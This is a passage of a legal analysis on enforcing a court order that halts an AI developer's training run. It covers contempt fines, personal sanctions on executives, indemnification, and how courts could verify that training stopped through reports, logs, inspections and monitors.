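The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*. Blackmun (1994) pointed out that criminal laws also announce their penalties in advance, and that anyone can avoid those penalties by obeying the law. Once the union had violated the order, it could do nothing to reduce the fine. The judge was also policing what Blackmun called "an entire code of conduct", over many months and a large part of the state. With $52 million at stake, the union was entitled to a jury. All nine justices agreed that the fines were criminal, though Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg each wrote separately about why.

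Bagwell binds Delaware because it rests on the constitutional right to due process and overturned a state court's judgment. It still allows an ordinary fine for each day that someone fails to do what a court has ordered, which Blackmun compared to jailing a person until he complies, the classic civil sanction. But the Developer's lawyers would have some grounds to argue that its fine is different, because a stop order mainly forbids conduct, the conduct happens far from the courtroom, and even two days at $500 million would far exceed the sum that troubled the justices.

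Blackmun did not treat the difference between forbidding and requiring something as decisive, because a judge can rephrase "Do not strike" as "Continue working". Scalia gave the difference more weight, as the older cases did. He thought civil contempt suited orders to perform an identifiable act, or "perhaps" to cease an ongoing one. An order to shut down a named training run seems to qualify for civil contempt on his view.

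A plaintiff can reduce the risk by tying the fine to paragraph 2 of the tighter stop order sketched above, which requires the Developer to stop the listed jobs and file a sworn statement. If the Developer were fined daily for disobeying that paragraph, it could comply and end the fine in an afternoon. Paragraph 1 restricts nearly everything the Developer might do with large models, now or later. Announcing a fine of $100 million for each future breach of paragraph 1 would look a lot like the Virginia judge's schedule of fines.

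### Would a judge really order $500 million a day?

A fine of $500 million a day is more than 16,000 times the largest on Laster's list, and there are no reports of a Delaware judge ordering anything close to it. Federal judges have also imposed small fines on large organizations. The D.C. Circuit cited fines of $50,000 a day against multibillion-dollar banks and $25,000 a day against a company with annual profits of $190 million. When a judge imposed fines that kept doubling on the city of Yonkers in 1988, an appeals court capped them at $1 million a day.

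The argument for a large fine is that past fines were small because disobedience was usually worth little. Withholding Gandhi-Kapoor's money was worth $658.62 a day, so $1,000 was enough, at least in theory. A judge applying the same rule to the Developer could justify a small fine only by finding that continued training is worth little. The Developer can also avoid the fine entirely by obeying.

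The Developer might have trouble credibly arguing that the $20 billion is only a forecast and that no judge should base a fine on it. When the plaintiff asked for the stop order, the Developer would have wanted the plaintiff to post a huge security, and to justify the amount it would have had to estimate how much a wrongful halt would cost. The plaintiff can quote that estimate when the judge is setting the fine.

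A better objection is that a fine that reached $20 billion could push even a large developer toward bankruptcy, hurting employees, customers and shareholders who had no say in the decision. If the plaintiff is a shareholder, it would pay part of the fine through the lower value of its shares. The size of the fine would also give the Developer its best argument for an emergency stay, and an appeals court that thought the amount outrageous might suspend the fine long enough for the run to finish.

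A judge would therefore probably start lower. The $13.9 million figure is the easiest to defend because it follows a published method step by step, and it would be hundreds of times larger than any daily fine on Laster's list. But it is the right number only if the Developer loses nothing except time. If the whole $20 billion is at risk, $557 million in fines is less than 3% of what the Developer stands to gain.

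Judges normally raise a fine that hasn't worked. In TransPerfect's case, the Delaware Court of Chancery offered to consider an increase if the company hadn't dropped its suit ten days after the deadline. *TransPerfect Spikes Nevada Suit, Avoids Chancery Sanctions* (Montgomery, 2019) reported that the company dropped the suit hours before the first $30,000 was due. Ten days is a quarter of the Developer's remaining run, so the plaintiff would do better to ask the court to set the whole schedule of increases, with a cap, in the first contempt order.

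### Who gets the money

A compensatory fine goes to the injured party, who has to prove an actual loss. Who receives a coercive fine varies. Laster added $1,000 a day to the amount that Hone and the fund owed Gandhi-Kapoor, so she would have received it. The Virginia judge sent most of the union's fines to the state and the counties.

If a fine of $13.9 million a day goes to the plaintiff, the plaintiff might start to hope that the training continues. The plaintiff could also give up the fines in a settlement. The mining companies and the union agreed to cancel the fines when they settled their dispute, and the judge let them cancel the $12 million payable to the companies. The Developer could likewise offer a shareholder a few hundred million dollars to drop the case and the fines. A state attorney general would presumably be less likely to accept such an offer.

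If the fine goes to the state, a private settlement needn't cancel it, but the fine then looks more like punishment. The Virginia judge refused to cancel the $52 million after the settlement, and Ginsburg took this as a sign that the fines were criminal. A judge could perhaps avoid both problems by making the fine payable to the court and promising to return some of it if the company complies promptly, though that would weaken the threat.

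Whoever is owed the money may wait a long time for it. In explaining why Gandhi-Kapoor shouldn't have to rely on ordinary debt collection, Laster listed the steps: obtain a final ruling, deal with any appeal, transfer the order to another Delaware court, locate the assets, get the judgment recognized in whatever state they are in, and have a sheriff seize and sell them. The Developer could easily finish its model before paying anything. A company with American data centers and bank accounts can't expect to avoid payment forever, but it could decide to launch the model first and deal with payment later.

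### Seizing property and paying legal bills

Seizure doesn't depend on the company's willingness to pay. Under Rule 70(c), the Delaware Court of Chancery can have its clerk, the Register in Chancery, issue a writ of attachment or sequestration against a disobedient party's property. The court can hold the property without selling it until the company complies. Paragraph 2 of the tighter stop order would also help here because it requires an act.

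The chips would be the most useful things to seize, but they are probably in another state, where the plaintiff would need a local court's help. Shares are easier to reach because Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware, wherever their owner is. The official comment on Rule 70 refers to the state's statute on attaching such shares. If the Developer owns its data centers or its sales business through Delaware subsidiaries, the court could seize its shares in those subsidiaries. Although this would leave the machines running, it could stop the Developer from selling the subsidiaries or pledging their shares for a loan, which would hurt a company that needs to raise billions of dollars to pay for computing.

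The judge would almost certainly also make the Developer pay the plaintiff's legal expenses for the contempt proceedings. Under Rule 88, the plaintiff has to submit a sworn summary of the work, with each person's hourly rate and hours. The award can also cover earlier work if the company never meant to obey. In the case about the coins, the defendants had agreed to the injunction and broken it within days, so Parsons also made them pay for the bank's work negotiating it, but not for the rest of the lawsuit. These awards don't need a jury, however large they are, because they compensate the other side.

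Contempt sanctions can be large compared with the amount in dispute. According to Justia's summary of a 2022 appeal, TransPerfect owed $1,148,291 in fees connected with its contempt, about 17 times the sum it had gone to Nevada to dispute. At $13.9 million a day, the Developer's fines would match those fees in about two hours.

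## Can directors, officers and employees be punished personally?

Shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine on their company. According to Fox Rothschild's *Receiver Appointed for Limited Basis*, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge declined in 2013 to fine Fuqi International heavily for failing to hold a court-ordered shareholders' meeting, because the fine would only hurt the stockholders. Sanctioning the people who chose to disobey avoids this problem, and a court can jail a person.

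A Delaware judge can punish directors, officers and employees personally, even if nobody sued them. But the plaintiff has to prove what each of them did, and the company may be able to pay on their behalf afterwards.

### Who has to obey

An injunction against a company also binds its officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, if they know about it. This principle, now in Rule 65(d)(2), is old. In *Chisolm v. Caines* (1954), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of South Carolina quoted a 1903 ruling that an injunction can bind someone who was never a party and never received a copy.

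The rule doesn't list directors, but Delaware judges treat them as covered because a corporation can only act through people. In the June 2026 case about the $10 million loan, Laster wrote that an order to an entity extends to the directors, officers and employees who act for it or cause it to act. He relied on a 1945 US Supreme Court decision, which reasoned that a party could otherwise evade an injunction by having "aiders and abettors" do what it prohibited.

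The same reasoning limits the order's reach. If one of the Developer's researchers quits and trains a similar model for a rival, on the rival's chips, the stop order doesn't apply to her because she isn't helping the Developer disobey it. If she knows that the Developer is secretly paying the rival to train the model, she may well be in contempt. The Developer's lawyers can argue that the order is wrong and appeal it, but they can't help the Developer disguise the training run.

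### Three men who were never sued

Laster held the borrower in contempt, along with its directors, Paul Wolfe and Garrett Vail, and its ultimate controller, Thane Ritchie. The final judgment didn't name any of the three men, but it bound "anyone acting in concert" with the borrower.

When Laster ordered them to explain themselves, the borrower filed a response on behalf of Wolfe and Vail but offered no separate defense of what they had done. Laster made all three men jointly and severally liable for the lender's expenses, so the lender can collect the whole amount from any one of them. He also told them to make sure the company obeyed his new injunction against the Paris lawsuit.

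The bankruptcy gave them a little protection. A bankruptcy filing normally triggers an automatic stay, which freezes most lawsuits against the bankrupt party. The judge in Chicago had lifted a stay so the Delaware case could go ahead, and Laster didn't count the borrower's return to the Chicago court as contempt. He tended to think the borrower should have appealed in Delaware first, but he didn't think that was obvious. He excused Ritchie on this point too, although Ritchie had never responded.

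The bankruptcy didn't excuse the foreign lawsuits. Laster quoted a federal ruling that the automatic stay doesn't prevent contempt findings necessary "to uphold the dignity of a court order". Another judge had said that otherwise a party could defy a court and then "seek shelter from a bankruptcy judge".

If the Developer filed for bankruptcy, it could probably delay paying a fine, but it would have a much harder time using the filing to justify further training. The automatic stay triggered by the filing ordinarily protects the bankrupt company rather than its executives.

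### TransPerfect and its owner

Wolfe and Vail might have done better with a defense of their own. Four years earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had thrown out a contempt finding against a chief executive who owned 99% of his company.

Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting started TransPerfect in 1992. After breaking off their engagement, they kept running the company together, but did it badly. In 2014 Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to break their deadlock. The court appointed a lawyer, Robert Pincus, as custodian to sell the company, and Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million. In its final order, in February 2018, the court kept exclusive jurisdiction over further disputes about the case. That August, TransPerfect moved its charter to Nevada.

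Pincus still had work to finish, which he charged to a fund that Shawe and Elting had both paid into. In May 2019 he announced that he would bill TransPerfect directly for his work on two lawsuits connected with the sale. The company didn't object in Delaware, and the court approved $65,203.85. TransPerfect then sued Pincus over the money in Nevada.

Pincus asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to hold TransPerfect and Shawe in contempt. TransPerfect responded by adding a claim to the Nevada suit. Three days before the Delaware hearing, it asked the Nevada court for judgment without a trial, and it refused to give Pincus extra time to answer. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that civil contempt was willful, but the Delaware court can consider willfulness when choosing the sanction. Chancellor Andre Bouchard was convinced that the contempt was deliberate. In October he held the company and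 Shawe in contempt and imposed the $30,000 daily fine, which the company avoided by dropping the Nevada suit.

Moving its charter to Nevada didn't free TransPerfect from the order, because it had been a party to the Delaware case. Bouchard mentioned the move only in a footnote.

On appeal, *Transperfect Global, Inc. v. Pincus* (Traynor, 2022) upheld the contempt finding and the sanctions against the company but vacated both as to Shawe. Bouchard had found that TransPerfect sued in Nevada, but not that Shawe told it to. To hold an officer or shareholder in contempt, even one who owns nearly all the shares, a judge must "specifically determine" that this person "bore personal responsibility" for the disobedience.

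The justices thought this important enough to excuse Shawe for not clearly making the argument before Bouchard, at a time when it "seemed apparent to all" that he had directed the lawsuit. They also pointed out that Bouchard had applied the right rule in April 2021, when he ruled on a contempt motion over TransPerfect's lawsuit against a law firm in New York. Bouchard found it "hard to imagine" that Shawe wasn't behind that suit, but there was no evidence that he was.

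The Delaware lawyer Pileggi (2022), in *The Standard for Individual Contempt for Corporate Actions*, reads the ruling to mean that a controller can violate an order personally by directing the company to violate it. This is closer to the ruling's text than the account Russo (2022) gave the US Supreme Court on behalf of TransPerfect in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. Russo said the Delaware justices had reversed because Shawe was not a party to the Nevada suit. If that were the whole reason, executives could escape contempt by doing everything in the company's name.

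The reversal made little financial difference. It left the company solely liable for the $1,148,291 in contempt-related fees, but the company had already paid them, and Shawe owned 99% of the company.

It's not clear that Laster's ruling against Ritchie, Wolfe and Vail meets the 2022 standard. He wrote that they controlled the borrower and had caused it to act, which sounds like personal responsibility, but his opinion doesn't identify an email, vote or instruction from any of them. None of them offered his own defense, but Shawe's failure to raise the point didn't hurt him, so the three would have an argument on appeal. They could appeal even though they were never sued. Seitz (2025), in *Keynetics Shareholder Trust and Gary Lutin v. Keynetics Inc*, ruled on an appeal that a non-party had joined in his own name. A plaintiff seeking sanctions against the Developer's executives shouldn't rely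 on their job titles.

### The people at the Developer

Suppose the Developer's board votes five to two to continue training despite the stop order. The chief executive passes the decision to the head of training, who tells thirty engineers to keep the cluster running.

The chief executive is the easiest person to punish. An email telling the head of training to carry on would prove the chief executive's personal responsibility, and the chief executive could purge the contempt by emailing an order to stop.

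The five directors who voted to continue also caused the violation, and the minutes would prove it. Avoiding a vote and leaving everything to the chief executive probably wouldn't have protected them. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that a command to a corporation is in effect a command to the people in charge of it, who are in contempt if they know about the command and "fail to take appropriate action within their power". The two dissenters are much safer because they tried to stop the violation and were outvoted.

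Following instructions is not a defense for the head of training, because the order binds employees directly. Inability to comply is a defense, so if the head of training tried to stop the run and the chief executive revoked their access, a judge would have no reason to punish the head of training.

Engineers are harder to judge. Large training runs often crash, and someone has to restart them from the last checkpoint. An engineer who knows about the stop order and restarts the run has clearly helped to violate it, and the logs would probably show who did it. Someone who repairs the cooling system for the whole data center has a much better argument that the repair wasn't a meaningful violation. An engineer who never heard of the order isn't in contempt. Judges are supposed to use the least power that will work, so they would probably start with the executives and threaten engineers only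 if that failed.

The plaintiff may have to prove all this without the executives' testimony or private papers. Traynor cited the same 1911 decision for the point that officers accused of contempt can insist on proof from other sources. But board minutes, work emails and cluster logs belong to the company, so the executives can't withhold them as private.

### Jeffrey Cohen's cars

A wealthy person can keep disobeying for months. Jeffrey Cohen ran Indemnity Insurance Corporation until Delaware's insurance commissioner took control of it in 2013 over suspected fraud. For example, to show that the company had $5.1 million in free cash, he had given investigators a bank mailing address that was really his own post office box. He resigned as chairman that August, but the seizure order still covered him because it prohibited anyone who knew about it from interfering.

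*In the Matter of the Rehabilitation of Indemnity Insurance Corporation, RRG* (Laster, 2014) describes how Cohen then monitored the acting president's email. On September 10 Laster issued a clearer order, and less than an hour later Cohen was meeting an employee who gave him a secret recording of a staff meeting. Cohen then got Verizon to cut off the company's phones and tried to have its electricity shut off.

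Laster made Cohen deposit $100,000 with the court, which he would get back at the end of the case if he obeyed. Cohen also faced a fine of $10,000 a day if he didn't make a good-faith effort to put the utilities in the company's name. He paid the deposit and cooperated on the utilities. But he refused to return three company cars unless the company paid him $30 million, and he filed lawsuits in Maryland that the seizure order prohibited. Laster had told him to contact the company only through lawyers. Cohen argued that he could talk to its employees because he was representing himself in Maryland and so was his own lawyer.

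On November 1 Laster gave the $100,000 to the company, demanded a new deposit of $500,000, and ordered Cohen to have someone else return the cars by Monday. Cohen returned two of them himself. He parked an Aston Martin diagonally across the entrance to the company's parking lot and a Mustang on the sidewalk in front of its main door, and kept the keys until the next day. The third car, a Range Rover, arrived ten days late.

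For this, Laster fined him $33,331 and made him pay for the towing and the legal bills. Cohen had reported net assets of over $43 million a few months earlier, so the fine was less than a tenth of a percent of his wealth. He still hadn't posted the $500,000, which he said he couldn't afford. (A federal court later sent him to prison, but for fraud.)

Cohen had cooperated on the utilities, a specific task with a deadline and a price. This is a reason to order the Developer's chief executive to stop named jobs by a certain hour. But the $33,331 fine came nearly four months after the September order, much longer than the 40 days the Developer needs.

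A deposit could help with the delay, because the court would already hold the money. For example, a judge could make the chief executive deposit $50 million and return it if the run stops on time. Forfeiting the deposit for any future violation would look more like the Virginia fines that the US Supreme Court called criminal, so tying the deposit to stopping that one run would be safer.

### Jail

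A judge who jails someone for civil contempt has to release them once they comply. Bouchard quoted the usual phrase, that the defendant holds the "keys to the jail." A fixed sentence, such as 30 days for disobeying, is a sanction for criminal contempt.

Coercive jail can last for years. H. Beatty Chadwick, a Pennsylvania lawyer, spent 14 years in jail for failing to hand over money in his divorce. If the only way to comply was to stop the run, the Developer's chief executive would be jailed for at most 40 days, because the run would then be over. Most chief executives would presumably comply well before then. Coercive jail must be able to produce compliance, so it makes no sense for a director who has already been outvoted or an engineer who no longer has access to the cluster.

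In practice, judges are slow to order jail. ZST Digital Networks, a Delaware corporation with its business in China, ignored an order to show its records to a shareholder. In 2013 the court appointed a receiver. After trying for five years to make the company comply, the receiver asked for arrest warrants against Bo Zhong, the chief executive, and his son Lin, the chief financial officer. Both had ignored the case until then.

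In *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks, Inc*, Laster (2018) rejected the Zhongs' objections but gave them 60 days to comply with a new order addressed to them by name, because due process entitled them to one last chance (Potter Anderson, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks, Inc*). They did not comply, and in January 2019, nearly seven months after the ruling, the court issued the arrest warrants (Sullivan, 2019, *Chancery Issues Arrest Warrants For Chinese Tech Execs*).

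A judge could give the Developer's executives hours rather than 60 days, since stopping a run takes much less work than producing a company's records. But a plaintiff can avoid the extra step by asking for orders to the executives at the start. The tighter stop order sketched earlier could have a third paragraph:

> 3. Within 24 hours, the Developer shall send this order to every director and officer, and to everyone who can start or resume a job listed in Schedule B. The chief executive and the head of training shall each personally direct that those jobs stop, and shall each file a sworn statement stating when they gave that direction and naming everyone who received it.

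This would settle who knew about the order, and an executive who did nothing would have violated it personally. The plaintiff could also sue the chief executive along with the company, as Florida did with Sam Altman.

### People outside Delaware

The Developer's executives probably live in California. Under a Delaware statute, directors of a Delaware corporation consent, by taking the job, to being sued in Delaware over how they do it. The statute also covers the most senior officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer. It probably doesn't cover the head of training, unless that person is among the company's best-paid executives or has agreed in writing to be covered. It almost certainly doesn't cover the engineers.

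A plaintiff could still argue that anyone who knowingly helps violate a Delaware order has submitted to the court's power. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 1985 for people outside a federal court's territory, but a Delaware judge wouldn't have to follow that decision. An engineer who has never been to Delaware would also have a reasonable objection.

Arresting people is harder still. Laster expected border arrangements to lead to the Zhongs' arrest on their next visit to the United States. The Developer's chief executive already lives in the country, but California police don't automatically enforce a Delaware warrant for civil contempt. States extradite people accused of crimes, and civil contempt isn't a crime. The plaintiff could ask a California court for help, but states generally have to respect only each other's final judgments, and a preliminary injunction isn't one.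 An executive who stayed away from Delaware might therefore avoid jail for 40 days.

Their shares in the Developer are easier to reach, because the law treats the shares as located in Delaware. The shares also probably make up much of a founder's wealth. A judge could have the founder's shares seized and held until the run stops. This is easier when the company keeps its own register of shareholders, as private companies do, than when brokers hold the shares.

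### Who pays in the end

A personal fine puts little pressure on an executive if the company pays it. Joint liability allows this, because the company can pay the whole amount as its own debt. To make sure the chief executive bears the fine personally, a judge would have to impose a separate one, as Laster did with Cohen.

The company might then want to reimburse the chief executive for legal expenses, judgments and fines. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute allows such reimbursement, called indemnification, only if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's best interests. In a criminal case, the executive must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful.

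The chief executive couldn't establish good faith just by arguing that a $20 billion model was in the company's interest, because the Delaware Supreme Court said in 2006 that a director who intends to break the law acts in bad faith. The company could probably reimburse an executive who relied on careful legal advice that the order didn't cover reinforcement learning on last year's model, but probably not one who knew the order covered the run and continued it. A plaintiff therefore has good reason to seek an explicit finding of willfulness, even though civil contempt doesn't require one.

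What the company can reimburse also depends on who sued. If a state attorney general sued, the company can reimburse an executive's fines as long as the executive acted in good faith. If a shareholder sued on the company's behalf, section 145 allows the company to reimburse only expenses.

The Developer's own people may make the decision. For a current director or officer, it falls to directors who aren't parties to the case, an independent lawyer or the shareholders. Those directors might be grateful for the model. While the case goes on, the company can pay an executive's lawyers in return for a promise to repay the money if the executive turns out not to be entitled to it. This arrangement doesn't cover daily fines.

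Many Delaware companies also have an exculpation provision in their charters under section 102(b)(7). It protects directors, and since 2022 senior officers, from having to pay damages to the company or its shareholders for certain mistakes. It wouldn't help here because contempt sanctions aren't damages for mismanagement, and the provision can't cover bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. It also doesn't protect officers from lawsuits brought on the company's behalf.

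Delaware lets a company insure its directors and officers even for things it couldn't reimburse itself. But ordinary policies commonly exclude fines and deliberate lawbreaking once a court has made a final finding. Until then, they usually pay for lawyers. A rich company might instead set up its own insurer, which Delaware amended section 145 to allow, as Fox Rothschild noted. The statute generally requires such insurance to exclude knowing violations of the law once there is a final finding.

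### Breaking the law for profit

Directors who vote to defy a stop order may also face claims from their own shareholders. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders claimed that the company's leaders had knowingly put profit ahead of mine-safety law. Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors are disloyal to a company if they knowingly make it break the law, even when they sincerely expect it to profit. A court had already reached much the same conclusion in 2004.

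A director of the Developer who votes to pay the daily fines and keep training has voted to break the law, because paying a fine doesn't lift the ban on training. Companies sometimes break contracts because paying damages is cheaper, and Delaware law doesn't treat this as disloyal in itself, but paying those damages usually settles the matter.

If the Developer paid $557 million in fines, a shareholder could sue on its behalf to make those directors pay the money back. Exculpation wouldn't protect them, section 145 wouldn't let the company pay the judgment for them, and their insurer would probably refuse to pay it. The directors would argue that the company gained far more by disobeying than it paid in fines, but it's not clear whether a Delaware judge would let them offset the fines with those gains.

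Shareholders don't always get that far. In the Massey case, Strine thought the shareholders had a plausible claim against the directors, but he refused to stop a merger with another coal company, partly because he thought the claim was worth little compared with the price of the deal. The right to sue on Massey's behalf then passed to the buyer. Shareholders of the Developer who had just gained billions from the new model might not be eager to sue, though any one of them could start a case.

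## How would the court find out whether training had stopped?

The Developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own training. An outsider can't easily tell whether the Developer is obeying the stop order at a data center, because it also uses the same kinds of chips to answer customers' questions. The plaintiff has to prove a violation and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Screenshots of a school-lunch program

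A Delaware dispute over school-lunch software shows how hard it can be to check whether a company is obeying a court order. In December 2016 the Delaware Court of Chancery barred Heartland, a payments company, from competing with a smaller firm called inTEAM until March 2018. Heartland could keep selling its menu-planning program, Mosaic, but without certain features that gave state officials direct access to school districts' records. Heartland's compliance therefore depended on what Mosaic could do, and inTEAM could see little of how the program worked.

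inTEAM asked the court to find contempt less than two months after the order. The court refused in April 2017, as Fioravanti (2021) recounts in *inTEAM Associates, LLC v. Heartland Payment Systems, LLC*. All of inTEAM's evidence predated the ruling behind the injunction. Heartland had filed sworn statements that Mosaic worked as it had before, apart from routine upgrades, and inTEAM had nothing to rebut them with.

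inTEAM tried again in February 2018. The court then lifted the injunction by mistake, and the Delaware Supreme Court had to restore it retroactively so that the motion could go ahead. Over Heartland's objection, the trial court allowed "narrow discovery" (the compulsory exchange of evidence) and held a two-day hearing in March 2021. Fioravanti rejected the motion that October, more than three and a half years after inTEAM had filed it.

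Much of inTEAM's new evidence was sales proposals, which described software Heartland had offered to supply but had not necessarily built. inTEAM's chief technologist had never used Mosaic or seen it running. He testified from screenshots and couldn't say when Heartland had added any forbidden feature. Heartland's witnesses knew the software, and the company's internal emails supported them. Eleven days after the order, someone had marked a request to turn off a forbidden login feature "Urgent or Emergency".

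Heartland may well have obeyed, and inTEAM hurt its own case when its chief executive contradicted his earlier testimony. But a company that was disobeying could also win if its witnesses were confident and the plaintiff had only screenshots. The plaintiff also risks having to pay the company's legal fees. Heartland asked for its fees, and Fioravanti called his decision not to award them "somewhat of a close call".

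A plaintiff suing the Developer should therefore ask the court to include ways to check compliance in the stop order itself, before there is any violation to allege.

### Sworn reports

The cheapest method is to make the Developer report on itself. A judge can require this in the injunction and specify what each report must contain. The reports would take a few hours of staff time, at the Developer's expense. The second paragraph of the stop order sketched earlier already requires one sworn statement, and a judge could require a new one twice a week.

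A sworn report matters because lying in it is a crime, and a lie discovered later makes everything else easier to prove. But the signer needs to know the facts. A chief executive can truthfully swear to know of no forbidden training if everyone has avoided telling them about it. It would be better to get the statement from whoever runs the computing cluster, along with a certificate in which the chief executive lists the people he or she asked. Someone who has personally broken the order might refuse to sign, because the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Corporations don't have that protection, so the Developer would have to find somebody else who could answer.

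A report can also be true and still leave out what the court most needs to know, because "we have paused training" can describe many different situations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause that covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. After that, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI disclosed these details, but a company with something to hide could announce a pause without them. The reports should therefore list computing jobs instead of describing the company's general policy.

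When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, it gave Delaware's attorney general a set of undertakings, mostly about who governs the company. They include advance notice of major governance changes and a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. They don't appear to require regular reports on what OpenAI is training, so the court couldn't rely on them to find out whether training had stopped.

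### Demanding documents and testimony

Discovery would let the plaintiff demand logs and emails and question employees under oath, instead of relying on the Developer's summary. The judge in the school-lunch case allowed discovery limited to the issues in the contempt motion, and a judge enforcing a stop order could do the same. After a final judgment, Rule 69(b) also lets a "judgment creditor" get discovery from anyone, which could include a cloud company. The Developer might object that a "judgment creditor" is someone who is owed money, so the plaintiff would be safer if the stop order explicitly granted discovery.

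Each side normally pays its own discovery costs, which could easily reach millions of dollars if the lawyers have to read a large company's email. If the Developer's evasions caused the expense, the judge could make the Developer pay some of the other side's costs. Under Rule 54(d), the Delaware Court of Chancery can charge a party for unnecessary expense at any time, whoever wins.

The main weakness of discovery is that it is slow. A company ordinarily has 30 days to respond to a request for documents, and the Developer needs only 40 days to finish training. A judge can shorten the deadline to a few days, but then the plaintiff has to know what to ask for. The cluster's job records since the date of the order could fit on a thumb drive, whereas a request for "all documents about training" would produce a huge volume of documents and a dispute over that volume.

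Those records may also be missing, because computer systems routinely delete old logs and people sometimes delete them on purpose. In 2009 Leo Strine held a businessman, Arie Genger, in contempt for having the leftover traces of deleted files wiped from his company's computers after an order to preserve documents. The stop order should require the Developer to keep its logs from the first day.

### What an expert would look at

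An expert can inspect the machines and records directly. Discovery rules let a party inspect another party's premises and equipment. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert and decide how the parties split the cost. Three specialists each working 50 hours at $800 an hour would cost $120,000.

The expert would probably start with the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips. It records which jobs ran, when, on how many machines and under whose account. If the Developer is still running the original job, the expert may be able to confirm that from these records in an hour. A new job with an innocent-sounding name takes longer to check, because the expert has to open its settings and see which model it loads and whether it changes that model's parameters.

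Checkpoints are harder to explain away. A training program usually saves the number of steps it has completed along with the model, so a checkpoint from day 70 is strong evidence that training continued after day 60. The expert can also compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the day-60 file and compute it again a week later. If the two match, nobody has altered that file, but the Developer could have copied it to another cluster and continued training there.

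Power readings would help catch a false scheduler log. Thousands of chips running at full load draw a lot of electricity, so a sudden halt in training should show up at the meter unless the chips switch to other work. The readings can't distinguish training from other work, such as serving customers, that also keeps the chips busy. Power use is therefore better for deciding where to investigate than for proving a violation.

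Cloud bills could reveal computing power that the Developer hasn't reported. An expert would compare them with the list of clusters in the sworn reports and look for a jump in spending after the order. A subsidiary or a friendly company might pay the bill instead, so the expert would need the affiliates' accounts as well.

Finally, the court could learn from the staff, since the engineers who keep a large run going talk to each other. An expert could ask an engineer what they worked on on a particular day and compare the answer with the logs. This works better without a manager present, though the engineer may want their own lawyer.

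OpenAI's safety work suggests that a frontier developer could have many other records. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes monitoring from training through deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the Developer followed that advice, a new safety document for a run it claimed to have halted would suggest that it had continued the run or was preparing to.

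### Checking a sample of chips

The expert can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the halted run needs 20,000 of the Developer's 100,000 chips. If the expert checks 20 chips and can tell what each is doing, the chance of missing the run is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1.2%.

The Developer could make the run harder to detect by using fewer chips. With 1,000 chips, the same check would miss it about 82% of the time, but work that takes 40 days on 20,000 chips would take about 800 days. A run small enough to escape a modest inspection would probably be too slow to be worth $20 billion.

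This calculation assumes that the Developer shows the expert all of its chips and doesn't pause the run during the visit. To deal with pauses, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the company's account of what it had trained. This would require changes to the chips' built-in software, and nobody had yet tried the design at scale, so the paper has no error rate from working data centers. The method also wouldn't detect training on chips the inspector doesn't know about.

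Surprise visits are more practical for a court case with 40 days left. The order would have to authorize them, since inspections in a lawsuit normally come with advance notice.

### Apple's e-books monitor

A compliance monitor stays on after the first inspection. The Delaware Court of Chancery can appoint special masters to handle parts of a case, and its broad powers over injunctions probably let it appoint a monitor too. But it seems to do so rarely, and there are no reports of a Delaware monitor overseeing anything like a training cluster. When the court sends an outsider into a company, it more often picks someone with the power to act, such as a receiver or the custodian it appointed in the TransPerfect case.

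The best-known fight over a monitor at a technology company involved Apple. In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. Her September injunction required Apple to pay for an outside monitor for two years, who would review its antitrust policies and employee training and recommend changes.

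About six weeks later she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour. He had little background in antitrust law, so he brought in an antitrust lawyer, Bernard Nigro, at $1,025 an hour. Their bill for the first two weeks was $138,432.

Apple objected to the rates and to a 15% administrative fee on top of them. It also objected to the access Bromwich wanted, which included early meetings with its senior executives and directors, among them Tim Cook. Apple pointed out that the injunction required him to evaluate its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so in its view he had nothing to evaluate yet. It accused him of running a roving investigation in which he had a financial interest.

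The dispute got worse when Bromwich filed a sworn statement about Apple's lack of cooperation, which the government used against the company. Apple asked Cote to remove him. She refused in January 2014, and Apple went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

The Second Circuit briefly paused the monitorship. In February it let Bromwich resume, but under a narrow reading of his job that the government had accepted. He could check whether Apple had adopted suitable policies and was teaching them to its employees. He could demand documents and interviews only on those subjects, and he could not investigate whether Apple was breaking antitrust law in other ways.

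In May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld Judge Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich. The judges criticized him for filing his statement alongside the government's brief, since a monitor works for the court. But they didn't think this or Apple's other complaints required his removal, and Apple hadn't followed the injunction's procedure for disputes about the monitor. That October the Justice Department recommended letting the monitorship end on schedule. It said Apple had improved its compliance program but complained that the company had never really cooperated with Bromwich.

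Apple lost nearly every ruling, but about five months passed between the injunction and the February decision on what Bromwich could ask for. The Developer would have finished its model in a quarter of that time, before the six weeks it took to appoint Bromwich were up. The stop order would therefore have to name the Developer's monitor and settle the monitor's fees and access.

The New York monitor also had an easier task in one respect, because he judged policies and training sessions, which Apple had no reason to hide. A monitor at the Developer would have to establish whether model training had stopped, and the company might be concealing that it had not.

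### Finding a monitor and keeping secrets

Most people who can read a training cluster's logs work for an AI developer, have worked for one, or hope to, and many own shares in one. University researchers often depend on these companies for computing power or grants. The Developer would object to anyone from a group that campaigns against frontier training, and the plaintiff would object to the Developer's former engineers.

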